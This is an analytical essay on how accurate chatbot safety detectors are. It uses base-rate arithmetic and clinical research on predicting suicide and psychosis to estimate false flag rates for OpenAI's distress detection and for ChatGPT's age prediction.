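OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) mainly measures the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. On conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, that share rose from 27.3% for the August version of the model to 92.6% for the October version. This differs from measuring detection, because a model could score perfectly by treating every user as if they were psychotic, which would give it a false positive rate of 100% as a detector.

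In Anthropic's tests on artificial requests involving clear risk, its three newest Claude models at the time responded appropriately between 98.6% and 99.3% of the time. On harmless requests, such as questions about research on suicide prevention, they refused to help at most 0.075% of the time. This measures Claude's refusals, not the classifier's false positives. The classifier could show a banner on every harmless request while Claude answered them all in full. Treating 0.075% as the classifier's false positive rate would therefore be a mistake, and would imply that 64% of its flags were right, assuming 90% sensitivity and a prevalence of 0.15%.

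More recent results also don't show how many people the detectors flag by mistake. OpenAI's post on safety summaries claims a 50% improvement in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a newer finding that OpenAI's models followed its policies in about 99% of replies during simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Better replies may matter more to someone in crisis than a correct flag does, but these figures don't measure the detectors' accuracy.

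Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the false positive rate of its distress detection on real users, and no other provider appears to have done so. Anyone calculating how many flags are wrong therefore has to assume a rate.

### The numbers for 800 million users

If OpenAI's estimates are the true prevalence, 1.2 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The detector assumed earlier (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity), applied to each user once a week, would flag 1.08 million of them and miss 120,000. It would also flag 1% of the other 798.8 million users, or about 8.0 million people, so about 12% of its flags would be correct.

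For psychosis and mania, the same detector flags 504,000 of the 560,000 affected users and 8.0 million unaffected ones, so only about 6% of its flags are correct.

These results depend heavily on the assumed false positive rate. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies that rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | False suicide flags per week | Suicide flags that are right | Psychosis flags that are right |
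|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0 million | 12% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 799,000 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 399,000 | 73% | 56% |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 93% | 86% |

Half of the flags for suicidal planning would be correct at a false positive rate of about 0.135%. For psychosis and mania, that rate is about 0.063%. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unaffected users, most of its flags for suicidal planning would therefore be correct, but most of its flags for psychosis and mania would be wrong.

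Nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to tell whether most of its flags are wrong, as in the first row, or whether its system is closer to the last row. A rate of 1% is a reasonable guess for a medical test, but a company that can tune a classifier on millions of conversations may do much better, especially when it looks only for explicit statements.

Human review raises the share of correct alerts in the two alert systems. Suppose that 8 million adults have set up a trusted contact, that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and that the detector catches 90% of these users and has a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 10,800 users correctly and 79,880 incorrectly, so 12% of flags would be correct. If reviewers passed on 95% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, contacts would receive 10,260 justified messages and 7,988 unjustified ones, raising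 the correct share to 56%. But users see the notice before the review takes place, so all 79,880 wrongly flagged users would still see it.

All of those inputs are invented, and two are probably pessimistic. OpenAI uses this system only for what it calls serious safety concerns, so it may well set a stricter threshold. People who name a trusted contact are also probably at higher risk than the average user, which would make more of the flags correct.

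### Correcting a count of flags

The calculations so far assume that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. To get that number, OpenAI had to find the relevant conversations among hundreds of millions of others. If it used an automated detector, the detector's mistakes affected the estimate.

The share of users whom a detector flags is the bottom of the fraction in Bayes' rule:

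flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the prevalence that would produce a given flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from imperfect tests. Suppose 0.15% was a raw flag rate, and the detector caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users. The true prevalence would then be 0.05% divided by 89.9%, or just under 0.06%. That would be about 445,000 people a week instead of 1.2 million, and two out of three flags would be false.

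| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected prevalence | Affected users per week | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167% | 1.33 million | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.111% | 889,000 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.056% | 445,000 | 33% |
| 0.14% | 0.011% | 89,000 | 7% |

A change of 0.14 percentage points in the false positive rate, which would be trivial in most uses of a classifier, changes the estimated number of affected people by a factor of 15. The psychosis estimate is even more sensitive to false positives. If 0.07% was a raw flag rate and the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of unaffected users, the true prevalence would be about 0.022%, or 178,000 people instead of 560,000.

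True prevalence can also be higher than the flag rate, as the first row shows. A detector with no false flags and 90% sensitivity misses a tenth of the real cases. If it missed half, a flag rate of 0.15% would mean a true prevalence of 0.3%, or 2.4 million people. Sensitivity could plausibly be low, because OpenAI describes these conversations as difficult to detect.

If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is a raw count of flagged users, it includes false flags, so the detector's false positive rate can't be much above 0.15%. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would have flagged about 1.1% of users, more than seven times OpenAI's figure. Either OpenAI's detector was far more specific than that, or the company corrected its count, for example by having people check a sample of the flagged conversations. This limit may not apply to the systems that reroute messages or start alerts, because they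 may use a different detector from the one OpenAI used for measurement.

Human checking would only partly solve the problem. Suppose reviewers read a week of conversations from 100,000 randomly chosen users. If the true prevalence is 0.15%, they should find about 150 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and sampling error alone would usually leave the estimate between about 0.13% and 0.17%. But if the reviewers also misjudged one harmless user in 1,000, they would wrongly add about 100 people and raise the estimate to about 0.25%. The reviewers would need to be almost as specific as a very good classifier, and clinicians often disagree in borderline cases.

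OpenAI does not say whether 0.15% is a raw flag rate, a corrected one or the result of a human-checked sample. Its researchers know about the problem and warn about small differences in measurement, but without the method and error rates, nobody else can put a sensible margin of error on the estimate.

The same uncertainty would affect any comparison over time. If true prevalence stayed at 0.056% while engineers cut the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the flag rate would fall from 0.15% to 0.10%, as if a third fewer users were planning suicide. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

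## What has research on predicting suicide and psychosis found?

Researchers have tried to predict suicide for more than seventy years. Unlike outsiders studying chatbots, they can usually check their predictions, because hospital and death records show who later self-harmed or died. They have repeatedly found that only a small share of the people labelled high-risk die by suicide, and that about half of the deaths, often more, are among people labelled low-risk.

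### Rating scales and the first follow-up studies

Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954) used suicide to illustrate how hard it is to predict infrequent events. Pokorny's *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) tested prediction in practice on 4,800 consecutive admissions to the psychiatric service of a Veterans Administration hospital. Pokorny had rated the patients on most of the measures that earlier studies had linked to suicide. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) gives the results after five years.

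| | Died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 30 | 773 | 803 |
| Lower risk | 37 | 3,960 | 3,997 |
| Total | 67 | 4,733 | 4,800 |

The high-risk label had a sensitivity of 45% and a positive predictive value of 3.7%. Its likelihood ratio was about 2.7, so it was somewhat informative. But it produced 810 errors, whereas predicting that nobody would die by suicide would have produced 67.

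Pokorny was less troubled by the missed cases. He expected some, since patients sometimes hide their plans and their circumstances change. He wrote that a test that found only half of future suicides would be very helpful if it had no false positives. He also calculated that if 0.5% of patients died by suicide each year, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right in only a third of the cases it flagged.

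Better data and statistics helped less than one might expect. Nielssen and colleagues describe a later study that used detailed Army records and machine learning to predict suicide among almost 54,000 US soldiers in the year after they left a psychiatric hospital. The 5% with the highest scores accounted for slightly more than half of the suicides, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, nearly four times Pokorny's. But only 1.3% of this group died by suicide, a lower share than in Pokorny's high-risk group. The Army model was better at distinguishing soldiers who died by suicide from those who did not, but suicide was much rarer in its population. About 0.13% of the soldiers died by suicide within a year, compared with 1.4% of Pokorny's patients within five years.

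*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) pooled 70 studies of questionnaires, biological tests and statistically derived scales. Each study labelled some patients high-risk and then followed them up. On average, 5.5% of those labelled high-risk died by suicide. A test of spinal fluid did best, at 21%, but that figure comes from six evaluations.

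Predictions of self-harm were right 26% of the time, more often than predictions of suicide, as expected because self-harm is more common. But in the 16 evaluations that Carter and colleagues rated as high quality, the figure was only 16.1%. Other research had found that about 16.3% of all people treated in hospital for self-harm harm themselves again within a year. The two groups of patients aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that the predictions added very little information.

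### What machine learning added

Since about 2015, many researchers have trained suicide prediction models on the millions of electronic records that health systems now hold. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 such models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models scored at least 0.80 on overall measures of accuracy, but for most, no more than 1% of the people flagged died by suicide.

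*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough review of machine learning for predicting suicide and self-harm. It covers 53 studies, found by searching eight databases up to April 2025, which together include 35 million records and 249,000 cases. It excludes studies that relied on self-reports and counts only deaths by suicide and hospital-treated self-harm.

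| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

The high sensitivity of 82% probably owes a lot to the case-control design of the studies behind it. A case-control study starts with people known to have harmed themselves, adds a comparison group, and tests whether the algorithm can separate the two. That is often easier than the task the algorithm would face in practice. A cohort study records what happens to everyone who passes through a setting such as a clinic. In the cohort studies, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who went on to die by suicide or harm themselves.

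Case-control studies can also report very high positive predictive values, because the researchers decide how many cases to include. In one Turkish study in the review, 45% of the 218 participants had attempted suicide and the rest were healthy, and the positive predictive value was 83.5%. With the same error rates, it would be about 12% if the prevalence were 2.1%, the average yearly prevalence of self-harm in the cohort studies. Spittal and colleagues corrected for prevalence in this way before calculating the predictive values in the table.

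The specificity of about 95% results largely from the choice of threshold. Many of these studies flag the 5% of patients with the highest scores, and where a study offered several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used that one. If the outcome is rare, flagging 5% of people guarantees a specificity of roughly 95%, even if the algorithm is poor. Sensitivity is therefore more informative. An algorithm that assigned scores at random would catch 5% of the cases, while the algorithms in these studies caught about 45%.

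Spittal and colleagues then asked how an algorithm with a given likelihood ratio would perform in six populations. A ratio of 10 is at the top of the range they had found, and 50 is far above it.

| Outcome within a year | Prevalence | Flags right at a ratio of 10 | Flags right at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20% |
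| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% | 43% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment | 16% | 66% | 91% |

A chatbot's users are much closer to the general population than to patients who have just left hospital. If a company used an algorithm of this quality to predict which users would die by suicide within a year, about 999 of every 1,000 flags would be wrong.

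The more promising results in the bottom rows cover a whole year, but hospitals mostly want to know about the next few days or weeks. In the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of people harm themselves, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* (2025) tested a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots are built on, and flagged the top-scoring 5% of patients. Of those flagged, 1.6% died by suicide within 180 days, 0.4% within 30 days and 0.2% within a week.

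### Why a high AUC can go with mostly wrong flags

Many of these studies report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to have the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1. Because each comparison is between one affected and one unaffected person, AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, and a model can have the same AUC whether the outcome affects half of the population or one person in 10,000.

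*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon and colleagues, 2018) reported an AUC of 0.861 for predicting suicide within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist. The top-scoring 5% of visits accounted for 48% of the suicides, but only 0.26% of the patients in that top 5% died by suicide within the 90 days.

In a million such visits, about 270 would be followed by a suicide. With an AUC of 0.861, each of these visits would on average score higher than about 86% of the other visits and lower than the remaining 139,000 or so. Flagging the 50,000 visits with the highest scores would find about 130 of the 270, so nearly all of the flags would be wrong even though the model ranks patients far better than chance.

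The choice of outcome also makes a large difference. Within 90 days, 5.4% of patients in the same top 5% attempted suicide, about 21 times the share who died. Judging the model only by deaths would overlook most of the harm it detected.

A stricter threshold raises the positive predictive value but lowers the share of attempts caught. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (2023) compared several models on similar visits and flagged only the 1% with the highest predicted risk. Its best model had an AUC of 0.858, and 11% of its flags were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days, but it caught only 18% of the attempts. A much simpler model did nearly as well, with 10% of flags correct and 16% of attempts caught, so more elaborate modelling of the same records probably wouldn't improve the results much.

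### How far to trust these studies

Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias and 26 to be at high risk, and could not tell for the other 24. The most common definite problem was how the researchers had selected patients. Many papers also left out basic details, such as how missing data were handled. Flaws like these usually make an algorithm look better than it is, so they don't suggest that the true predictive values are higher than reported, and they are a good reason to distrust the best individual results.

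The review concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older rating scales. But a month later, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reported in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* that five models had performed well in external validation, where a model is tested on different data from those used to build it. They found 167 models, only 14 of which had been tested this way, and rated every study that developed a model as being at high risk of bias.

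The disagreement is partly about what a model is for. Spittal and colleagues judged each algorithm as a flag that is either right or wrong about each person. Seyedsalehi and colleagues gave more weight to how well a model ranks people and whether its probabilities are calibrated. A model's probabilities can be accurate even when most flags based on them are wrong. Seyedsalehi and colleagues also point out that without a model, clinicians rely on their own judgement of risk, which may be no better. A flag that is usually wrong may still justify offering someone care, depending on what the care involves.

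### From suicidal thoughts to suicide

Health-record models mostly infer risk from indirect evidence such as diagnoses and past treatment. A distress detector reads what people say about themselves, so research on people who told someone they were thinking about suicide is a closer comparison. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies of 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom later died by suicide. The researchers treated expressing suicidal thoughts as if it were a test for suicide.

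| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Other groups | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |
| All studies | 41% | 86% | 1.7% |

The predictive values come from the 29 cohort studies, which followed people for nine years on average. About 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. Among people outside psychiatric care, including primary care patients, soldiers and prisoners, the figure was nearly 80%.

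More specific statements seemed to indicate higher risk. Suicidal thoughts in general were associated with about three times the odds of suicide, and a suicide plan with 8.5 times the odds. These figures are rough, because only four studies looked at plans and results varied enormously across the review. Still, they give some support to OpenAI's decision to count explicit planning separately from vaguer signs.

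They also show how much detecting a statement differs from predicting a death. A detector that flagged every user who wrote about a real suicide plan, and no one else, would have a positive predictive value of 100% for detecting those statements. But if one user in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, and writing about a plan raises the odds a hundredfold, a larger increase than any of the 71 studies found, about 1% of the people it flagged would die by suicide within the year.

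### Predicting psychosis

Research on predicting psychosis starts with people doctors already worry about. Specialist clinics use long structured interviews to decide whether someone is at "clinical high risk". The interviewer asks about suspicious or unusual beliefs, odd perceptions and confused speech, and rates how severe and frequent they are. Most people who meet the criteria have mild versions of psychotic symptoms. For instance, a student might often feel that strangers on the bus are talking about her, but be able to accept that they probably aren't. Others qualify because they had a brief psychotic episode that ended by itself, or have a family history of psychosis and have recently been coping much worse.

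Most people judged to be at clinical high risk of psychosis don't develop it in the next few years. A 2012 meta-analysis by the psychiatrist Paolo Fusar-Poli and colleagues estimated that 22% did within one year and 36% within three. A larger analysis from 2021, by a team that included him, lowered those estimates to 15% and 25%.

In 2015 Fusar-Poli and colleagues pooled 11 studies to measure how well the interviews predict psychosis. The studies followed 2,519 people referred to high-risk clinics for a little over three years on average. Sensitivity was 96% and specificity was 47%, so the likelihood ratio for meeting the criteria was only about 1.8. The interviews are therefore much better for ruling out later psychosis than for identifying who will develop it. If 15% of the people referred to a clinic go on to develop psychosis, meeting the criteria raises a person's chance to about 24%,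 while not meeting them lowers it to about 1.5%.

Risk is therefore concentrated mostly before the interview, when a worried relative or doctor decides that someone needs to be seen. Without that step, the criteria predict psychosis much less well. Fusar-Poli and colleagues calculated that fewer than 6% of people in the general population who met the criteria would develop psychosis. Even to get that figure, they had to assume the same error rates as in the clinics, because nobody had measured them elsewhere. Brief odd experiences are fairly common among healthy people, so an interviewer who screened the public would probably give the label, and the stigma that can come with it, to many people who would never become ill.

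In 2015 Gillinder Bedi and colleagues tried to predict psychosis from interviews with 34 young people at clinical high risk, five of whom later developed it. Their program measured how closely each phrase related in meaning to the next, along with some features of grammar, and classified all 34 people correctly. In 2018 Cheryl Corcoran and colleagues trained a similar program on a different group and tested it on Bedi's, where it was right 79% of the time. Predicting that nobody would develop psychosis would have been right for 29 of the 34, or 85%. However, five cases are far too few to establish an error rate.

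Online activity has given weaker signals. In 2020 Michael Birnbaum and colleagues used Facebook messages and images from 223 volunteers to distinguish people with schizophrenia-type disorders, people with mood disorders and healthy people, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.77. The study used a case-control design with three groups of similar size, so the results are a poor guide to how such a program would perform among hundreds of millions of users, very few of whom are psychotic.

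### What carries over to chatbots

The 6% to 17% from Spittal and colleagues is not an estimate of how many of OpenAI's flags are right, because those algorithms were predicting future events from records that might be months or years old. A detector of explicit suicidal planning has to recognise something already in the text, and it can be far more specific than 95%. Explicit planning is also more common than suicide. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of planning in a single week, which is 15 times the share of the general population that dies by suicide in a year.

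OpenAI's psychosis category covers possible signs of a current emergency, while high-risk interviews forecast a first episode that may be years away. Someone who tells a chatbot that the government has replaced his family may already be psychotic. A clinician could find out by talking to him that day, but would have to wait to find out whether a forecast was right.

The clinical results are much more relevant if a company treats a flag as a forecast. A user who writes about a plan may not act on it, and most people who express suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide. An unflagged user may also be in danger, since many of the people who died in the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled had not mentioned suicidal thoughts when assessed. Chatbots might miss fewer such people, because some people confide in them but not in their families or therapists. A chatbot can also ask a follow-up question,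 which a model that uses old health records can't.

A chatbot could also have an advantage in predicting immediate risk. The shortest forecasts that Spittal and colleagues reviewed covered 30 days, so their review provides little information about someone who writes that he is going to kill himself tonight. Such a statement is probably much stronger evidence than anything in a health record. But the base rate for a single day is tiny, since one death per 10,000 people per year is about one per 3.65 million per day. Even evidence that raised the odds 10,000-fold would leave the chance of death that day at about 0.3%, though the chance of an attempt would be considerably higher.

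These findings apply to chatbots only by analogy, because no published study appears to have tested a chatbot's distress detector by linking users' conversations to their later hospital or death records. A study that looked only at deaths would have to be very large. Among a million users with the general population's suicide rate, about 100 would die by suicide in a year. A detector that flagged the 0.15% who showed explicit signs of planning would flag 1,500 people, and if their risk were 100 times the average, about 15 of them would die by suicide that year. Hospital-treated self-harm would be a more practical outcome to study. At the 1.5% a year that Spittal and colleagues give for self-harm in the general population, there would be about 15,000 cases, enough to estimate what share of flagged users later harmed themselves and what share of the self-harm occurred without a flag.

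## How often does age prediction mistake adults for minors and minors for adults?

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT's age prediction had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI has not published an error rate, and there seems to be no figure for how often the system classes adults as minors. About one in ten ChatGPT users is a minor, so most age flags can be right even if the system wrongly restricts tens of millions of adults.

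### How ChatGPT sorts its users

OpenAI set out the plan in September 2025 in *Building towards age prediction* (2025). It planned to treat users as under 18 by default if it was unsure of their age or had incomplete information, and to give adults a way to prove their age. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that even the most advanced systems "will sometimes struggle to predict age". The rollout was in its early stages in December, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). OpenAI extended it worldwide in January 2026, except in the EU, where it was due within weeks.

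In August 2026 OpenAI named the under-18 version ChatGPT for Teens and added more features. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users are switched to this version automatically if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The launch covered free and paid personal accounts worldwide, though full availability in Australia was set for 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

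OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about to the signals OpenAI listed in January. Someone who doesn't use ChatGPT during school hours and asks about quadratic equations at 5 pm could be a pupil, a teacher or a parent helping with homework. Because some teenagers lie about their age, the system can override the date of birth a user has given, which would otherwise be much stronger evidence than these signals.

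OpenAI also updates its predictions, so an adult can use the ordinary version for months before a new prediction moves the account to the version for minors. More adults are therefore wrongly flagged at some point during a year than on any given day.

### What a flag changes, and how an adult contests it

A user flagged as under 18 can still use ChatGPT, but it handles some subjects differently. OpenAI's January list covers gore, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. ChatGPT for Teens also adds reminders to take breaks and prompts that steer homework requests towards a tutoring mode, and it shows no ads. The user can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. An age flag alone doesn't alert parents, because alerts require linked accounts.

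When a new prediction moves an account out of the adult version, OpenAI emails the user and prompts them to verify their age. An outside company, Persona, checks the user's age by asking for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If the user submits a document, Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. If the user passes, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running age prediction on the account.

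OpenAI says that verification isn't available on every account, and that a temporary fault in its mobile apps shows the option to people who can't use it. Adults who have been reclassified by an updated prediction can verify at any time, while others have to check whether their settings offer it.

### What the 12% figure means

Most readers learned of the Wall Street Journal's error rate for OpenAI's age prediction through other outlets. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* gives it as roughly 12% of cases "at times", on a service with about 100 million weekly users under 18. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, writes that the system mistook minors for adults 12% of the time.

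The 12% is almost certainly the share of minors whom the system classed as adults. Neither wording makes this quite clear, but the other readings don't fit the other numbers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so 12% of all users would be 108 million minors classed as adults, which is more than the total of 100 million minors. If the 12% were a share of the users classed as adults, it would be roughly 100 million, and the system would have missed nearly every minor. Missing 12% of minors makes the sensitivity 88%, and if that rate applied to all 100 million minors, about 12 million of them were getting the adult version.

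"At times" suggests that the rate varied, perhaps because OpenAI was adjusting the threshold or the model. There seems to be no later figure.

Neither article explains how OpenAI arrived at the 12% miss rate. To measure it, OpenAI needed a group of users whose real ages it knew from some other source. Teenagers who gave their true age when they signed up are the easiest to find, but the system most needs to catch those who lied. A 15-year-old who claims to be 21 has given the system a misleading signal and may be careful about what else they reveal. If OpenAI tested the system mostly on honest teenagers, the system probably misses more than 12% of the dishonest ones.

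The 12% became news because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. The company's wellbeing advisory board unanimously opposed the plan, and in March 2026 OpenAI postponed it indefinitely. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Engadget that, according to reports at the time, one reason was that the system wasn't identifying enough teenagers. The 12% would have been less alarming if the adult version had differed from the teenage one only in how it discussed dieting.

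### An outside test

Outsiders can't measure the miss rate, but they can test whether the system fails to detect particular users who appear to be minors. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers registered some accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and used them over many days in August and September. None of these accounts switched to the teenage version, even when the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. ChatGPT also didn't ask any tester to verify their age.

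If the system caught 88% of minors like these, and its errors were independent, its chance of missing even three accounts in a row would be about 1 in 580. Either its sensitivity has fallen a long way or these accounts were much harder to classify than average. The second seems more likely, because adults were working through prepared prompts, and their hours and habits may have looked like those of adults. But a plain statement that the user is 13 is about the strongest evidence a conversation can contain, so a system that doesn't flag the user after it must be giving a lot of weight to something else, such as the registered age.

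The result is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule about incomplete information. New accounts have little history, so the rule, read literally, would put every new user in the teenage version, including adults. In practice, OpenAI seems to accept a stated adult age at first. This keeps adults who give their real age from being wrongly flagged on their first day, but it also lets teenagers who lie about their age use the adult version.

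*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to the report that much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. This objection has no obvious bearing on the accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it rates.

Detecting teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in is a separate problem, because a logged-out session has no account history. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, OpenAI had yet to explain how it would detect these users, according to Common Sense Media.

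### Adults classed as minors

Adults began complaining while OpenAI was still testing the system. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were put in the teenage version, and quotes Reddit users who would rather cancel than send a selfie. These complaints show that the error happens, but they are almost no help in estimating how often. On a service this large, an adult error rate of 0.1% would affect about 900,000 people and a rate of 5% about 45 million, and either could produce a Reddit thread full of complaints. Complaints also reveal only one kind of mistake, since a 16-year-old given the adult version has no reason to report it.

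Torney told Engadget that OpenAI had published neither false positive nor false negative rates (*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI must know how many people have passed Persona's check after being flagged, which would give a minimum for the number of adults it has misclassified. The true number would be higher, because some adults don't notice the change, don't mind it or refuse to verify.

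### A billion users, 100 million of them minors

OpenAI says ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. Suppose a service has a billion users, 100 million of them minors, and screens them all with a system that flags 88% of minors and 5% of adults. The system would flag 88 million minors, miss 12 million, and wrongly restrict 45 million adults. Of its 133 million flags, 66% would be correct.

The adult error rate is the invented figure, so the next table varies it. The last column shows results for the same detector on a service where only 1% of users are minors.

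| Adults wrongly flagged | Adults restricted, if 10% of users are minors | Flags that are right, if 10% are minors | Flags that are right, if 1% are minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% | 47% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% | 15% |
| 9.8% | 88 million | 50% | 8% |
| 15% | 135 million | 39% | 6% |

If 10% of users are minors, most flags are correct until the system wrongly flags about 9.8% of adults. That limit is much higher than the 0.135% for explicit suicidal planning. But even with a high share of correct flags, the second row has 45 million adults wrongly flagged as minors.

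OpenAI prefers the safer version, which lowers the threshold for flagging a user as a minor. Suppose the scores of minors and adults follow bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that the system can catch 88% of minors while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% of minors would raise the share of adults wrongly flagged to 12%. The system would find 7 million more minors but restrict 63 million more adults, nine for each extra minor, and most of the users it flagged would be adults.

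The errors would fall more heavily on the youngest adults, because a first-year university student probably uses ChatGPT much as a 17-year-old does. If 60 million of the adults are 18 or 19 and the system flags 40% of them, but only 2.5% of older adults, the overall rate is still 5%, yet 24 million of the 45 million restricted adults are 18 or 19. The minors the system misses are likely to be concentrated among 16- and 17-year-olds, although it can also miss a 13-year-old who writes like an adult.

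False flags can distort estimates of minors as well as estimates of distress. In this example, a company that only counted flags would report 133 million minors.

### Who is left to screen

The example assumes that age prediction has to find all 100 million minors, but some of them state their age at sign-up and go straight into the teenage version.

If 60 million of the 100 million minors are honest about their age, 940 million users remain, of whom 40 million, or 4.3%, are minors. The same detector flags 35.2 million of these minors and the same 45 million adults, so only 44% of its flags are right. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but self-declaration has removed the minors who were easiest to identify and none of the adults. Once about 49 million minors have declared their age, more than half of the detector's flags are wrong.

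Two accurate descriptions of the same system can therefore sound very different. About 68% of the people in the teenage version would be minors (95.2 million of 140.2 million), but 56% of the people put there by age prediction would be adults. That share of adults is probably higher in practice, because minors who lie about their age are harder to detect. If the detector caught only 60% of them, it would miss 16 million, and only 35% of the people it flagged would be minors.

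Verification reduces the number of adults wrongly flagged, because OpenAI stops predicting the age of adults who have proved it. If 200 million adults verified their age, and they were no easier or harder to classify than the rest, the 88% detector would wrongly flag 35 million adults instead of 45 million, and half of its flags would be correct.

### Other companies' systems

*For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, puts ChatGPT's system in the same category as YouTube's. Both infer age from behaviour rather than from a document or a face. YouTube began testing its system in the United States in August 2025, using signals such as the videos people search for and watch, and the age of their accounts. Adults it misclassifies can appeal with an identity document, a credit card or a selfie. Since 2025, Meta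 has used AI to look for teenagers on Instagram who have given an adult birthday, and it moves them to restricted accounts.

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its characters. It combines its own prediction model with outside verification to assess age. An adult wrongly flagged as a minor now loses the service's main feature, rather than only some of its content.

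Anthropic's case differs most because the company allows only adults to use Claude. According to heise online's *Youth protection*, it looks for "subtle signs" that a user is under 18 and blocks accounts it suspects. Anthropic also says it reviews accounts whose users state in a conversation that they are minors, and disables those it confirms belong to minors. Such a statement is much stronger evidence than a subtle sign, though the user may be quoting someone or writing a story.

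Nobody outside Anthropic knows what share of Claude's users are minors. If it is 1%, only 15% of the users flagged by a detector with 88% sensitivity and a 5% adult error rate would be minors, as in the table. Per million users, it would flag 8,800 minors and 49,500 adults. For half of the flagged users to be minors, the adult error rate would have to be below about 0.9%. At 0.1%, the detector would flag only 990 adults, and 90% of flagged users would be minors, if it could still find as many minors. So a company that blocks accounts on an adults-only service needs a far more specific detector than OpenAI does, because minors are rarer there and a mistake harms the user more.

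### Estimating age from a face

Persona's live selfie is a second test, and it can also be wrong. Software estimates a person's age in years from their face, and the operator decides which estimates pass. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation: Age Estimation and Verification*, a test of six algorithms on millions of photographs from government records. The average error on visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in a similar test in 2014.

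An average error of three years matters a great deal for anyone close to 18 but hardly at all for a 45-year-old. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which reported in 2025 ahead of the country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, found that face-based estimates were least dependable near the age limit, where people may need another kind of check.

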